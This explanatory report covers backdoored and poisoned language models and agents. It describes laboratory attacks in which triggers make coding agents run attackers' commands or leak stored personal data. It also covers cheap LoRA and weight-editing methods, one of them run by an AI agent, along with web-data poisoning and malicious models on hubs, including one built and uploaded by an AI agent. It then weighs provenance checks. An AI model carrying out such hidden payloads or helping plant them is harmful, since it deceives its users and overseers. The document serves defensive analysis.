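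With the heavier of two levels of poisoning, the attack succeeded on these projects between 84.1% and 94.8% of the time, depending on the model and payload. With the lighter level, it succeeded between 32.7% and 63.4% of the time, although the same backdoors worked at least 85.9% of the time on tasks like those in the training data. When the researchers reduced the poisoning much further, in a test with one of the payloads, the attack never worked on unfamiliar code. Only one of the 12 conditions had any false activations. They averaged 5% and all came from one project.

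Planting the backdoor lowered both models' benchmark scores, so the researchers briefly trained them further on ordinary coding tasks. The smaller model's score on TerminalBench-Lite, a test of work at a command line, fell from 31.0% to 24.1% after the attack, then rose to 35.6% with the further training, which would give a user a reason to prefer the compromised version. Its attack success rate also rose slightly, from 94.8% to 96.2%. The larger model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real bugs, fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and did not recover, ending at 47.3%. The paper's statement that further training recovers most or all of the loss holds for this model only if runs that hit the time limit are left out, and a user would have to wait through those runs.

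The researchers made their training examples with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and then ran the same models in two other agent programs without adapting them. The average attack success rates were:

| Agent program | 4-billion-weight model | 9-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 97.0% | 91.0% |
| Pi | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| Codex CLI | 37.3% | 63.0% |

The attack became less reliable when the tools looked less like those in the training examples. An attacker who can't know which program a victim uses would have to accept lower reliability or train the model for several programs.

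The models also learned to mention the trigger in their written reasoning before they issued the command. Someone reading that reasoning as the agent worked could have noticed the attack, although few users read it. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the poisoned examples, success on unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one. Syros and colleagues suggest that even larger models might learn the rule without the reasoning, but they did not test any. They also left out settings in which a person steps in during the task, so the success rates apply only to agents working unattended.

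An attacker may not need access to post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) poisoned 0.1% of the text used to pretrain small Qwen3 models from scratch, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents. The largest model, with 4 billion weights, ran the attacker's command in roughly 92% of triggered cases. A company that fine-tunes a base model on clean data could therefore unknowingly pass on a backdoor.

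All of these are laboratory results. Matsuoka reviewed the public evidence up to August 5, 2026 and found no documented case of a complete attack, from a dormant implant to coordinated destruction across many systems.

### Data that leaks through an agent's tools

A data leak may go unnoticed, unlike deleted files. Zhang and Pei (2026) showed this in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, using agents that answer questions about a particular field. In their scenario, someone downloads a model advertised as a specialist assistant and runs it locally. The agent keeps a memory of the user's name, location, contact details and past conversations, and it can search for information online. When a question contains certain ordinary words from the field, the model answers it but also looks up the stored details and sends them to the attacker through its search tools.

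The researchers tested three open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-Nemo (12 billion weights) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, in three fields: livestreaming, care for people with Alzheimer's disease, and AI courses. They ran the tools in an isolated environment with invented user data. In every configuration, the models looked up the memory and then contacted the attacker's server in response to more than 94% of triggered questions. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell by less than 1%.

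The false activation rate was at most 1.2% with single-word triggers and 0.3% with longer ones. But the untriggered questions came from a general-purpose collection, so these rates don't show how often the models would leak data on untriggered questions from the same field as the triggered ones. Accidental leaks might not matter much to the attacker, who still receives someone's data while the user gets a normal answer.

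Zhang and Pei also estimated how much would leak in a longer conversation, where the attacker's server sends back text that leads the agent to ask for more personal information. They estimated that about 7.8 of ten personal details would leak after five turns if the user keeps cooperating, and less than one if the conversation has only a one-in-four chance of continuing at each turn. They calculated these figures from measured success rates and did not observe them in real conversations. The figures are rough, since the formula printed in the paper gives only five or six details for the cooperative user.

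The attack can leak personal information only if the agent has that information stored and can send requests out.

### Why filtering the input doesn't help

Many agents have filters against prompt injection, which look for text written to instruct the model. If a web page contains an instruction to forward the user's files, the filter may recognise it because the text itself is malicious.

With a backdoor, the malicious instruction is already in the weights, and the input only has to contain the trigger. A caregiver's question about a dementia drug could be enough. The filter doesn't catch the question because, as Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) write in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, "there is no malicious prompt to filter".

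Zhang and Pei tested two filtering products, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, on text returned by the attacker's server. When that text was simply relevant to the question, about 99% of it passed each filter. This is unsurprising, because the filters checked only incoming text and the stolen data was in the outgoing request. Zhang and Pei recommend controls on outgoing requests instead, but did not test any.

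A prompt injection and a triggered backdoor can look identical in a log, since both end in the same unwanted tool call. Matsuoka notes that they need different evidence and remedies. Deleting a malicious web page ends a prompt injection that depended on it, but if the page only contained a trigger, the backdoor is still in the model and will respond to the next page with that trigger. An attacker can also combine the two methods by planting a trigger where an agent is likely to read it.

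### Why running the model locally doesn't help either

People often run open-weight models on their own machines for privacy. A company that hosts a model receives everything its customers type and could store or read it without a backdoor. A local model removes that risk because the text never goes to a provider.

A backdoor doesn't depend on the provider, though, because the weights produce the payload wherever they run. The harness then carries out the payload with whatever access the user has granted. On a personal computer, that may include the user's documents, saved passwords and work accounts. Zhang and Pei built their scenario around local models for this reason, and point out that a hosted service with a strict list of permitted connections can be less exposed.

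Disconnecting the machine from the network stops a leak. Matsuoka writes that a local model in full isolation has no way to "phone home", even if its weights encode malicious intent. The agent's tools must be isolated too, which rules out web searches and online services, often the reason for using an agent. Isolation doesn't stop the other payloads. An agent can still delete the client archive, and a chatbot can still give the lawyers a false answer about a contract.

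## What it costs to plant a backdoor, and what the price leaves out

In 2026 several security researchers reported planting a backdoor in an open-weight model for less than $100, but most of their figures cover only rented computing. An attacker also needs skill, a way to get people to download the model, and a payload that works on their machines.

### Why fine-tuning is cheap

The developer of the base model has already paid for pretraining, which is by far the most expensive stage. The largest model in the data-poisoning study by Souly and colleagues had 13 billion weights. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says that each model was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, or roughly 260 billion tokens for the largest. Commercial developers often use many times more. A fine-tuning set of 2,500 examples, each 1,000 tokens long, has 2.5 million tokens, about a hundred-thousandth of that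 260 billion.

A small set of training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor because the model can already write code, follow instructions and use tools. The attacker only has to train it to behave differently in certain situations.

A LoRA adapter reduces the cost further. Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A matrix W with d rows and k columns has d × k weights. Ordinary fine-tuning can change all of them, while LoRA leaves W alone and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

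```
W' = W + B·A

B has d rows and r columns
A has r rows and k columns
numbers to train = r·d + r·k = r(d + k)
```

The person training the adapter chooses the number r, which is called the rank. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, or about 0.8% as many.

The product B·A has the same shape as W, so it can change every weight in the matrix, but not all of them independently. A measures how strongly each of r patterns is present in the input, and B determines what each pattern adds to the output. Having only r patterns is a severe limit if a model has to learn a new language, but a backdoor may need little more than a way to recognise the trigger and steer the model towards something it can already do.

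The main saving is in memory. Training software stores several extra numbers for every weight it adjusts, and a common set-up needs about 16 bytes per weight in total. Adjusting all the weights in a model with 7.6 billion of them therefore takes more than 120 gigabytes, too much for any ordinary GPU (the type of processor that trains and runs these models). Sam Labbe, in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU* (2026), describes an adapter for a model of this size with about 43 million numbers, or 0.6% of the base model. Training those takes about 0.7 gigabytes, on top of about 15 gigabytes for the frozen weights and some working space, so one modest GPU is enough.

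The saving in computation is smaller, because every training example still has to pass through the whole model. Training is short mainly because there are so few examples.

### What researchers spent

The adapter that Labbe describes came from the security company ProjectDiscovery, which explains its costs in *How abliterated models can get you pwned* (October 2026). An "abliterated" model has been edited so that it no longer refuses requests. The company first trained two backdoored versions of a small Qwen model, with 1.5 billion weights, and a clean one for comparison. This took about 40 minutes on a single rented GPU. Moving to the 7.6-billion-weight version took about two and a half hours and cost about $8. The whole project cost less than $50.

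ProjectDiscovery ran the larger model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When the trigger appeared, the model made the agent send the project's passwords and keys to a server that ProjectDiscovery controlled. This happened in all 50 tests with the trigger, and the model responded correctly in all 50 tests without it. A backdoor that worked 94% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of working in all 50.

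Katie Paxton-Fear, who teaches cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works with the security company Semgrep (TechNews, *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人*, 2026), spent a similar amount. In July 2026 she poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for under $100 (Priyadarshini, *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, 2026). Ten malicious training examples were enough to make the model run an attacker's code (ThreatCluster, *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats*, 2026).

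Cheap backdoors were possible before 2026. In February 2025 an engineer, Shrivu Shankar, announced a model called BadSeek in a forum post, *Show HN* (2025). He had made it from a 7-billion-weight Qwen coding model in 30 minutes on one GPU, with fewer than 100 examples. He gives no price, but at roughly $3 an hour, the rate for ProjectDiscovery's final run, half an hour would cost less than $2.

BadSeek inserts malicious code into some of the web pages it writes. Shankar explains in *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* that he retrained only the first layer, so that the later layers respond as if the operator had asked for the malicious code. He wanted the finished model to have exactly the same structure as the original, so he didn't use an adapter. A user who checked only the file's layout would find nothing added.

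### A backdoor without any training

In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a model's weights and told it to plant a backdoor by editing the weights directly instead of training the model. The agents ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2. They targeted five vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and respond in text.

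Three of the targets check images for harmful content. The agent had to make each one rate a harmful image as safe if the image contained a pattern too faint for a person to notice. The other two read text in documents, and the agent had to make them give a fixed wrong answer.

The agent worked without internet access, so it couldn't look up published attacks. It examined how the target processed images and looked for neurons that were nearly inactive on ordinary ones. It then rewrote some of these neurons to pass a signal from the pattern to the output. The agent changed less than 0.03% of the weights in each of the image checkers.

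The backdoors worked on 93% to 100% of harmful images, and accuracy on ordinary images changed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the document readers, the success rate was between 78% and 100%. It was lowest on shop receipts, because the trigger often failed to produce the attacker's exact answer on tall, narrow images. In those cases the model gave a garbled version of the attacker's answer and never the right one.

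Each completed backdoor cost about $10 to $29, and those in the image checkers took one to two and a half hours. Another attempt had cost $8.34 when Anthropic's safety filter stopped it after half an hour. These are list prices for using Claude. They leave out the data-centre GPU on which the agent tested its edits, and the tools, instructions and scoring system the researchers built for the agent.

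All the targets worked with images, but Dabholkar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a researcher named Penha used Google's Gemini to edit a backdoor into a small text model.

| Experiment | Model | Hardware and time | Reported cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE (Mada, 2026) | Five models, 8 to 117 billion weights | One GPU, 14 minutes to a few hours | About $30 | Computing |
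| Paxton-Fear (Priyadarshini, 2026) | An open-weight model | About an hour | Under $100 | Money spent |
| ProjectDiscovery (2026) | Qwen2.5, 7.6 billion weights | One 24 GB GPU, about 2.5 hours | Under $50, of which about $8 for the final run | Computing, including smaller trial models |
| BadSeek (Shankar, 2025) | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion weights | One A6000 GPU, 30 minutes | None given | – |
| *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar and colleagues, 2026) | Five vision-language models, about 1 to 4 billion weights | One A100 GPU, about 1 to 2.5 hours for the image checkers | About $10 to $29 per backdoor | Use of Claude, without the GPU |

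Mada doesn't specify whether the AISLE figure of $30 covers each model or all five. The difference matters little in practice, since the total would be at most $150.

None of these prices includes the researchers' time. Mada did the AISLE work alone and assembled the training data by hand, and Shankar built BadSeek over a weekend. The prices mostly leave out failed attempts too. ProjectDiscovery's total includes its trial models, and Dabholkar and colleagues list the run that the filter stopped, but the figures for AISLE and BadSeek cover only training that worked.

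Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* (2026) gives some idea of the labour. The company's team allowed itself a day, tried several approaches and backdoored a small Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights. At $100 an hour, one engineer's eight-hour day would cost $800, which is a hundred times what ProjectDiscovery paid for its final run but still affordable for a determined individual.

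### Poisoning the web instead

Someone who can't persuade people to download an altered model could try to influence a famous one by planting text on the web for its developer to collect.

Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested how much planted text this would take. They trained models of four sizes, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained every combination three times, which made 72 models. The poisoned documents were meant to teach the model to continue with random words whenever a certain marker appeared in the input.

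The researchers measured how improbable the resulting text was, using 300 passages with and without the marker. One hundred documents did not reliably plant the backdoor in any of the models, but 250 worked at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

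With 250 documents, the 600-million-weight model was a partial exception to the pattern. The effect appeared later and was about half as strong as on the larger models, though still well above the level at which text becomes noticeably worse. With 500 documents, the four sizes behaved almost identically.

Anthropic notes that the largest model in the study was small by current standards, and that nobody knows whether the pattern continues at larger sizes. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish. Earlier work found it harder to make a model write vulnerable code or ignore its safety training, so 250 documents may not be enough for either. The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them collected and past the developer's filters.

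Some of these limits may be weaker than they look. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, a summary of a July 2026 paper by Graf and colleagues, says that adding text to the web is cheap and that nobody can inspect a whole pretraining collection. On the payload, Mada cites a 2025 study of code models in which about 20 poisoned examples out of 450,000 planted a working backdoor.

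A poisoned model also goes through further training before release. Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents* reports that, in the same study, 50 to 100 examples teaching the model to ignore the trigger made the backdoor much weaker, and 2,000 almost removed it. Those examples contained the trigger, so a developer who didn't know it couldn't write them. This makes the result less reassuring than Briefly suggests, even though developers use far more than 2,000 safety examples. Zhang's poisoned base models still ran the attacker's command after further training on clean data.

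Fine-tuning a finished model gives the attacker much more control. They can choose all the training data, test the backdoor the same afternoon and try again if it fails. Someone who plants text on the web may wait a year for the next model, without knowing whether the developer collected the documents or whether the backdoor survived. Planting text does have one large advantage, because the developer distributes the model. A backdoor in a major company's official release would reach everyone who trusts that company, while a stranger who uploads a modified model has to find users for it.

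### Does a low price lower the barrier?

It does remove one barrier. A company that wanted its own language model with a hidden rule would once have had to pay for pretraining, which restricted this attack to organisations with a great deal of money. Open weights and adapters have brought the computing cost within reach of a student. Whether that produces more successful attacks depends on several other things, and a simple formula shows how they combine:

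```
N = D · u · t · s
```

The number of downloads that end in harm is N = D × u × t × s, where D is the total number of downloads, u is the share put to a use in which the payload could do damage, t is the share of those that ever meet the trigger, and s is the share of those on which the payload works. The formula doesn't include the price of a GPU. Suppose a model gets 2,400 downloads, one in ten goes into an agent with permissions useful to the attacker, one in ten of those meets the trigger, and the payload works half the time. N is then 12. These three shares are invented, but because the shares multiply, a small value for any one of them sharply reduces N.

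**Skill.** Security researchers, engineers and academics ran these experiments, so the results are weak evidence of what a beginner could do. Much of the work was choosing the training examples and checking that the resulting rule wasn't looser than intended. Skill is the requirement that AI agents have changed most. In *TrojanMaxxing*, the agent worked out which weights to edit, a job that until recently needed a specialist, though the researchers still had to define the task and build the scoring system. Coding agents can also produce training examples, as they did for Syros and colleagues.

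**Getting the model adopted.** Unknown uploaders can still find users. Harabor and colleagues found more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their name. Individuals uploaded most of them, and a few have had millions of downloads. But most uploads attract few users, and reaching a particular company is much harder than reaching a random group of hobbyists. An agent can write a convincing description page and open new accounts cheaply, but it can't easily fake a reputation.

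**The trigger has to reach the victim's model.** ProjectDiscovery's trigger was a phrase in the user's message, and an attacker usually can't control what a user types. The attack is easier if attackers can send the trigger themselves, for example by uploading a harmful picture with the trigger pattern in it to get it past an image checker. Otherwise they have to choose a trigger that the victim will encounter in normal work, such as a particular codebase. A common trigger does harm more often but, like the topic triggers described earlier, is also easier for testers to set off.

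**The payload has to work on the target's system.** ProjectDiscovery trained its model specifically for Codex, and the backdoors that Syros and colleagues planted were less reliable in agent programs they had not trained for. Many users also run quantized versions of the models they download. When Dabholkar and colleagues quantized their edited models, most either lost the backdoor or gave so many wrong or malformed answers that a user would have noticed, though one of the edited image checkers kept its backdoor and worked normally. An agent could test a payload against many programs and formats at little cost, so this obstacle may shrink, but the agent can't test a private system it has never seen.

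An attacker who uploads a model risks being traced, because the upload leaves an account, a time and a file that investigators can study later. A payload that steals data also needs somewhere to send it. ProjectDiscovery's model carried only a web address, from which it fetched its commands. This lets an attacker change the commands long after the download, but the attack stops if the hosting company takes the page down, and the company's records may identify the page's owner. A model that writes a vulnerable line of code is harder to trace because it doesn't need any connection, but the attacker still has to find out where the code went and break in.

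AI agents don't necessarily reduce this last risk. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case that the security company JFrog found on November 24, 2026. An AI agent, doing work a criminal would normally do by hand, had built a fake Llama model that stole passwords and keys, then published it on Hugging Face from a new account. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malware ran on the agent's own machine and posted the agent's access key and database password online. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, uploaded another malicious "model", which had no weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

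### What people have found on model hubs

The agent's uploads, like the other confirmed attacks, contained ordinary malware and no backdoor in the weights. In October 2026 investigators found many imitations of popular models on Hugging Face that secretly mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers. Antipov (2026) reported in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* that one of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

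A month later Düzgün, a security researcher, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and reported five malicious models, or about one repository in 650,000. The five had 2,428 downloads in total. The title of the report, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), is slightly misleading, since Hugging Face counts downloads and one person can download a model several times.

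Two accounts had uploaded the five models. One had published two "uncensored" models, each with a Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of the machine. The program sat at the end of the GGUF file, after the weights, in a part that the software that runs models does not read. At first nothing would have started it. On November 26, the account's owner changed the chat templates so that the models would begin each answer with a command that would start the program if the user copied and ran it. The other account used the templates of its three models to make coding agents download and run a script.

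In all five cases, the attack was in the package around the weights. Fogel and colleagues had demonstrated the template method in the laboratory earlier in the year, but Düzgün found no earlier public report of anyone combining it with a program hidden in the same file. Hugging Face had disabled all five files by November 29, but an identical copy of one was still available from Ollama, another source of models for personal computers, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick found the copy and warns in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) that the files remain on the machines of people who already downloaded them.

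Backdoored weights circulate, but the known examples are labelled demonstrations. Shankar published BadSeek's weights, and since April 2026 Featherless has offered *Qwen2.5 7B Instruct Backdoored* (2026), a model backdoored for research. PoisonGPT, which Mada gives as the example of this kind of attack having "already happened in the wild", was also a labelled demonstration. It shows only that such a model can get onto a hub, not that a criminal has used one.

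### The suspicion about DeepSeek

The best-known suspicion about a major developer concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose open-weight models are widely used. In November 2025 the US security company CrowdStrike reported tests of DeepSeek-R1 as a coding assistant. With neutral prompts, 19% of the code it wrote had security vulnerabilities, compared with about 27% when the testers said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The location has nothing to do with how the code should work, so the difference resembles the effect of a backdoor triggered by a politically sensitive topic.

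A behaviour is also only a backdoor if somebody chose it, and the results don't show that anybody did. Almost three quarters of the code for Tibet had no such vulnerability, whereas the backdoors researchers plant often work nearly every time. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code, and suggested that the problem was a side effect of political training. Chinese rules require AI models to follow official positions, and training a model to react negatively to certain subjects could also make it do worse work when they come up.

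A careful attacker might plant a weak effect because it would look like an accident. The outputs alone can't show whether the effect was deliberate, though the vulnerable code is a problem for programmers either way. Evidence of intent would have to come from the training data or from people who worked on the model.

### Why the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence

By early December 2026, no public report appeared to have confirmed a harmful backdoor in the weights of a publicly available model, apart from demonstrations. The lack of reports is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have been likely to find such a backdoor.

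The scan of Hugging Face would probably have missed this backdoor. Düzgün's tool looks for suspicious templates and data hidden in the file, but it doesn't run the model. When it cleans an infected file, it copies the weights unchanged. Like the hub's own scanners, it can't find a rule stored in the weights.

A victim might mistake the attack for an ordinary coding error or a prompt injection. Some backdoors may also be dormant because their trigger hasn't yet appeared.

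Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the point more exact. Let p be the probability, before any search, that at least one harmful backdoor of this kind is in circulation. Let q be the probability that somebody would have confirmed it by now if it were. After a search that finds nothing, the probability becomes:

```
p(1 − q) / ( p(1 − q) + (1 − p) )
```

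Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a backdoor, and investigators search it and find nothing. If they would have caught such a backdoor nine times out of ten, the probability falls to about 9%. If they would have caught it one time in twenty, it falls only to about 49%. Nobody has measured the detection rate, q, but given the available methods, one in twenty is more plausible than nine in ten.

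There is also reason to think that harmful backdoors in weights really are rare, since criminals already have easier methods. The fake model with no neural network gave its makers control of the victim's computer as soon as the victim ran it, with no training and no waiting for a trigger. A backdoor in the weights makes more sense for an attacker who expects the victim to use safe file formats and malware scanners, or who wants to stay hidden for a long time. Such attackers are probably less common, but they would be the hardest to catch.

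## What a model's provenance can and cannot show

A downloader can learn something about a model without running it by checking its provenance, meaning its origin and history. The law practice with the contract-review model would want to know whether its file is the one the publisher released, who that publisher was, which earlier model it was built from and how it was trained. Cryptography can show whether a file has changed and whose key or account signed it. Records of a model's origins and training are usually much less complete.

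### Is this the file that was published?

A cryptographic hash function calculates a short fingerprint, called a hash, from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common one, produces a hash of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one digit of one weight gives a completely different hash. The function's design makes it infeasible to construct a second file with the same hash.

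The contract-review firm calculates the hash of its model and publishes it. The lawyers do the same calculation on their copy, and if the results match, the files are identical. A mismatch means that the download was damaged or that someone altered the file on the way. But if the hash is on the same web page as the file, an intruder who can replace one can probably replace both. The lawyers then need a hash from somewhere else, or a signature that the intruder can't produce.

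### Who published it?

A digital signature uses two linked keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign the hash. Anyone can then use the public key to confirm that the signature was made with the private key and that the hash has not changed since it was signed.

A model is usually a folder of files. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released OpenSSF Model Signing, a common format for signing such folders (OpenSSF, 2025). The signing software hashes each file and signs the full list of hashes (*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, 2026).

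The lawyers still have to know that the public key belongs to the contract-review firm. Sigstore, a signing system that the format supports, addresses this by tying each signature to an online account. The signer logs in through an identity provider and signs with a temporary key linked to that account, and a public log records the signature. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), this greatly reduces the work of managing keys. To check a model, the user supplies the files, the signature, the signer's expected identity and the provider that confirms that identity, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows.

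The user has to check a model's signature against the correct identity. PoisonGPT was uploaded from an account whose name was a misspelling of the real developer's, and the uploaders could have validly signed the model under that name.

The value of a signature also depends on who made it. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that some software-sharing sites sign whatever people upload. Their signature shows that a copy matches the upload, but they will also sign a release uploaded with a stolen password or token.

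*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers often sign a model's weights but not its templates and configuration files, which people edit afterwards. An attacker could therefore tamper with the chat template without invalidating the signature. Signing every file and checking the signatures each time the model runs would prevent this, but the paper reports that open model hubs rarely do so.

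### A valid signature on an unsafe model

Even a signature that covers every file shows only who released the model and that it hasn't changed since. A backdoored model would pass the check if the contract-review firm had unknowingly trained it on poisoned data and then signed it, or if an attacker had knowingly signed it.

A signature still improves security by ruling out tampering between the publisher and the user, and by making the publisher easier to hold responsible. It also lets people share test results. If a laboratory tests a model and publishes the file's hash, the lawyers can confirm that the results apply to their copy and not to a similar file with the same name.

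### What was it made from?

On Hugging Face, an uploader can name a model's base model in an optional field on the model's page, but nobody verifies the entry. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1,922,385 models and found a base model listed for 29.6% of them and training datasets listed for 7.1%. Some of the models without a listed base model had none, because their makers trained them from scratch.

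An AI bill of materials lists a model's components, such as its base model, datasets and licence, in a standard form that software can read. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used an automatic tool to generate one for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The publishers had not supplied these documents, so the study measured how much the tool could gather from their pages.

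The average score for completeness was 54 out of 100, and the highest was 68.7. About 39% of the documents named a dataset, and 25% gave any training settings. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. Several fields, including the one for training information, were empty in every document. This may be partly due to the tool, since some publishers do describe their training in ordinary prose.

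A bill of materials generated this way also includes any false claims on the page. If the contract-review firm listed the wrong base model there, the bill of materials would contain the same error.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

A model's weights contain evidence of which model it was derived from, regardless of what the publisher wrote. Fine-tuning usually changes the base model's weights only slightly. Two models trained separately have unrelated weights, even if their architectures are identical.

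Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, describe a tool that uses this. It takes samples of weights from the same positions in two models and calculates their cosine similarity:

```
similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)
```

Here a and b are the two lists of sampled weights, a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists as vectors. A result of 1 means the lists are proportional, and a result near 0 means they are unrelated. A quantized copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool combines this measure with three others and reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model of about 15 gigabytes.

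Bin Adil and Aamir used their tool to compare 15 real models with eight possible base models. Of the 120 pairs, 13 were true matches according to the publishers' documentation. The tool found all 13 and matched none of the other 107. The test was small and they designed it themselves, and they warn that deliberate disguise can defeat methods of this kind.

The same samples can help with merged models, which people make by combining the weights of several models without further training. A merged model's weights are roughly a weighted average of its parents' weights:

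```
y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + ... + αₙxₙ,   where α₁ + α₂ + ... + αₙ = 1
```

The list y holds samples from the merged model, each x holds the matching samples from one parent, and each α is that parent's share. The tool finds the shares that fit best. For one merged model with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true values. The tool only works if it has samples from the right parents.

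Such tests can't detect distillation, in which someone trains a separate model to imitate another's outputs. The imitator may behave like the original, but its weights don't descend from it. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a different weights-only test, which separated true descendants from distilled models without error. The test gives the same score whichever model is treated as the original, so it can't show which of two related models came first.

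Other tests use only a model's outputs, which helps when the weights are on someone else's server. *Stemma* (2026) compares how models choose among a limited set of answers, because exact wording can change with a new prompt or more fine-tuning. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on the random order of a developer's training examples. Later examples leave stronger traces in the model, so text that reflects this order probably came from a descendant of that developer's model. Two earlier output-based methods also have trouble showing which model descended from which, according to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026).

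A similarity score also has to be compared with scores for unrelated models. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model came from Alibaba's. Bin Adil and Aamir write that people argued over the number for days until someone compared it with the figures for unrelated models, which were roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

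For the lawyers, a match would confirm that the contract-review model came from the base model named on its page. But a backdoored fine-tune of that base model would match too. An edit to a few neurons would barely change the score, although a much more detailed comparison with the base model can sometimes reveal the edit.

### How was it trained?

A build attestation is a signed statement about how a computer system produced a file. SLSA, a widely used framework for these statements, has fields for the system's identity, its instructions and settings, and the hashes of the components it used. For a fine-tuned model, those components would include the base model and the training data.

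Erfan and colleagues describe several research tools that create provenance records. One, AIBoMGen, writes a signed bill of materials during training. Another, AICert, uses secure hardware to tie the training settings and data hashes to the finished model.

If the data was poisoned, the attestation would correctly record the hash of the poisoned data, so someone with access to the data still has to examine it. The record becomes more useful after someone discovers the poisoning, because users can then identify every model that lists the same dataset.

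Proof of training goes further by using cryptography to prove that a developer followed a particular procedure, possibly without revealing the data. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the cost is currently prohibitive for models with billions of weights trained on trillions of examples. Current methods also mainly verify simple facts, such as whether the training data included a certain item.

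### The Miasma attack

In June 2026, attackers showed that malicious software can carry genuine attestations. Their attack, which the security company Wiz named Miasma, targeted software packages and code repositories, not model weights. SANS Internet Storm Center reports that on June 1 the attack compromised at least 32 packages from the software company Red Hat. Together, the packages averaged about 80,000 downloads a week.

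The attackers had taken over a Red Hat employee's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store and build code. They used it to add an automated job to the company's repositories. The job obtained a temporary publishing credential, as any job in those repositories could, and published altered packages. Securonix (2026) explains that the attestations were valid because Red Hat's own system had built the packages. The attackers had inserted their code before the build began.

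Active Miasma attacks had affected more than 473 package files at over 100 organisations by the time NSFOCUS published *AI Security Incident Case*. In a later wave, the attackers planted files that made AI coding tools run malicious code when a developer opened a project.

Attestations can still provide a little protection after someone has tampered with the source repository, though Securonix concludes that they provide none. According to Nesbitt, this kind of attestation lists the repository, the version of the code and the automated job that built the package. A user who accepted packages only from one known job might have rejected the malicious ones, and investigators can use the same details to find the affected versions. But a user who only checked that the attestation was valid would have installed the malware.

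Someone who took over a model developer's account could do the same with weights by fine-tuning the model on poisoned data. The resulting model would come from the right company's system with a correct attestation, and the poisoned data would be listed as one of its components.

### Where the chain breaks

If the company that made the base model signed its weights, the signature stops matching once the contract-review firm fine-tunes them, because the new file has a different hash. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that every such change requires a new measurement and a new signature.

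| Step | What happens to the record | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The base developer's signature no longer matches | The firm's own signature and a correctly named base model |
| Merging | The model now has several parents, which its page may not name | A list of the parents and their shares |
| Conversion and quantization | Most or all of the stored numbers change | Enough detail for someone else to repeat the conversion exactly |
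| Re-uploading | The file may be identical but appears under another account | The original signature, copied along with the file |

Quantization is the step where gaps in provenance are hardest to repair. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, of which 198 contained weights. None recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the conversion under the study's rules and confirm that the result was identical. In 148 cases, the original weights and other necessary data were available, but there was no full record of the software and settings used, which the GGUF format has no field for.

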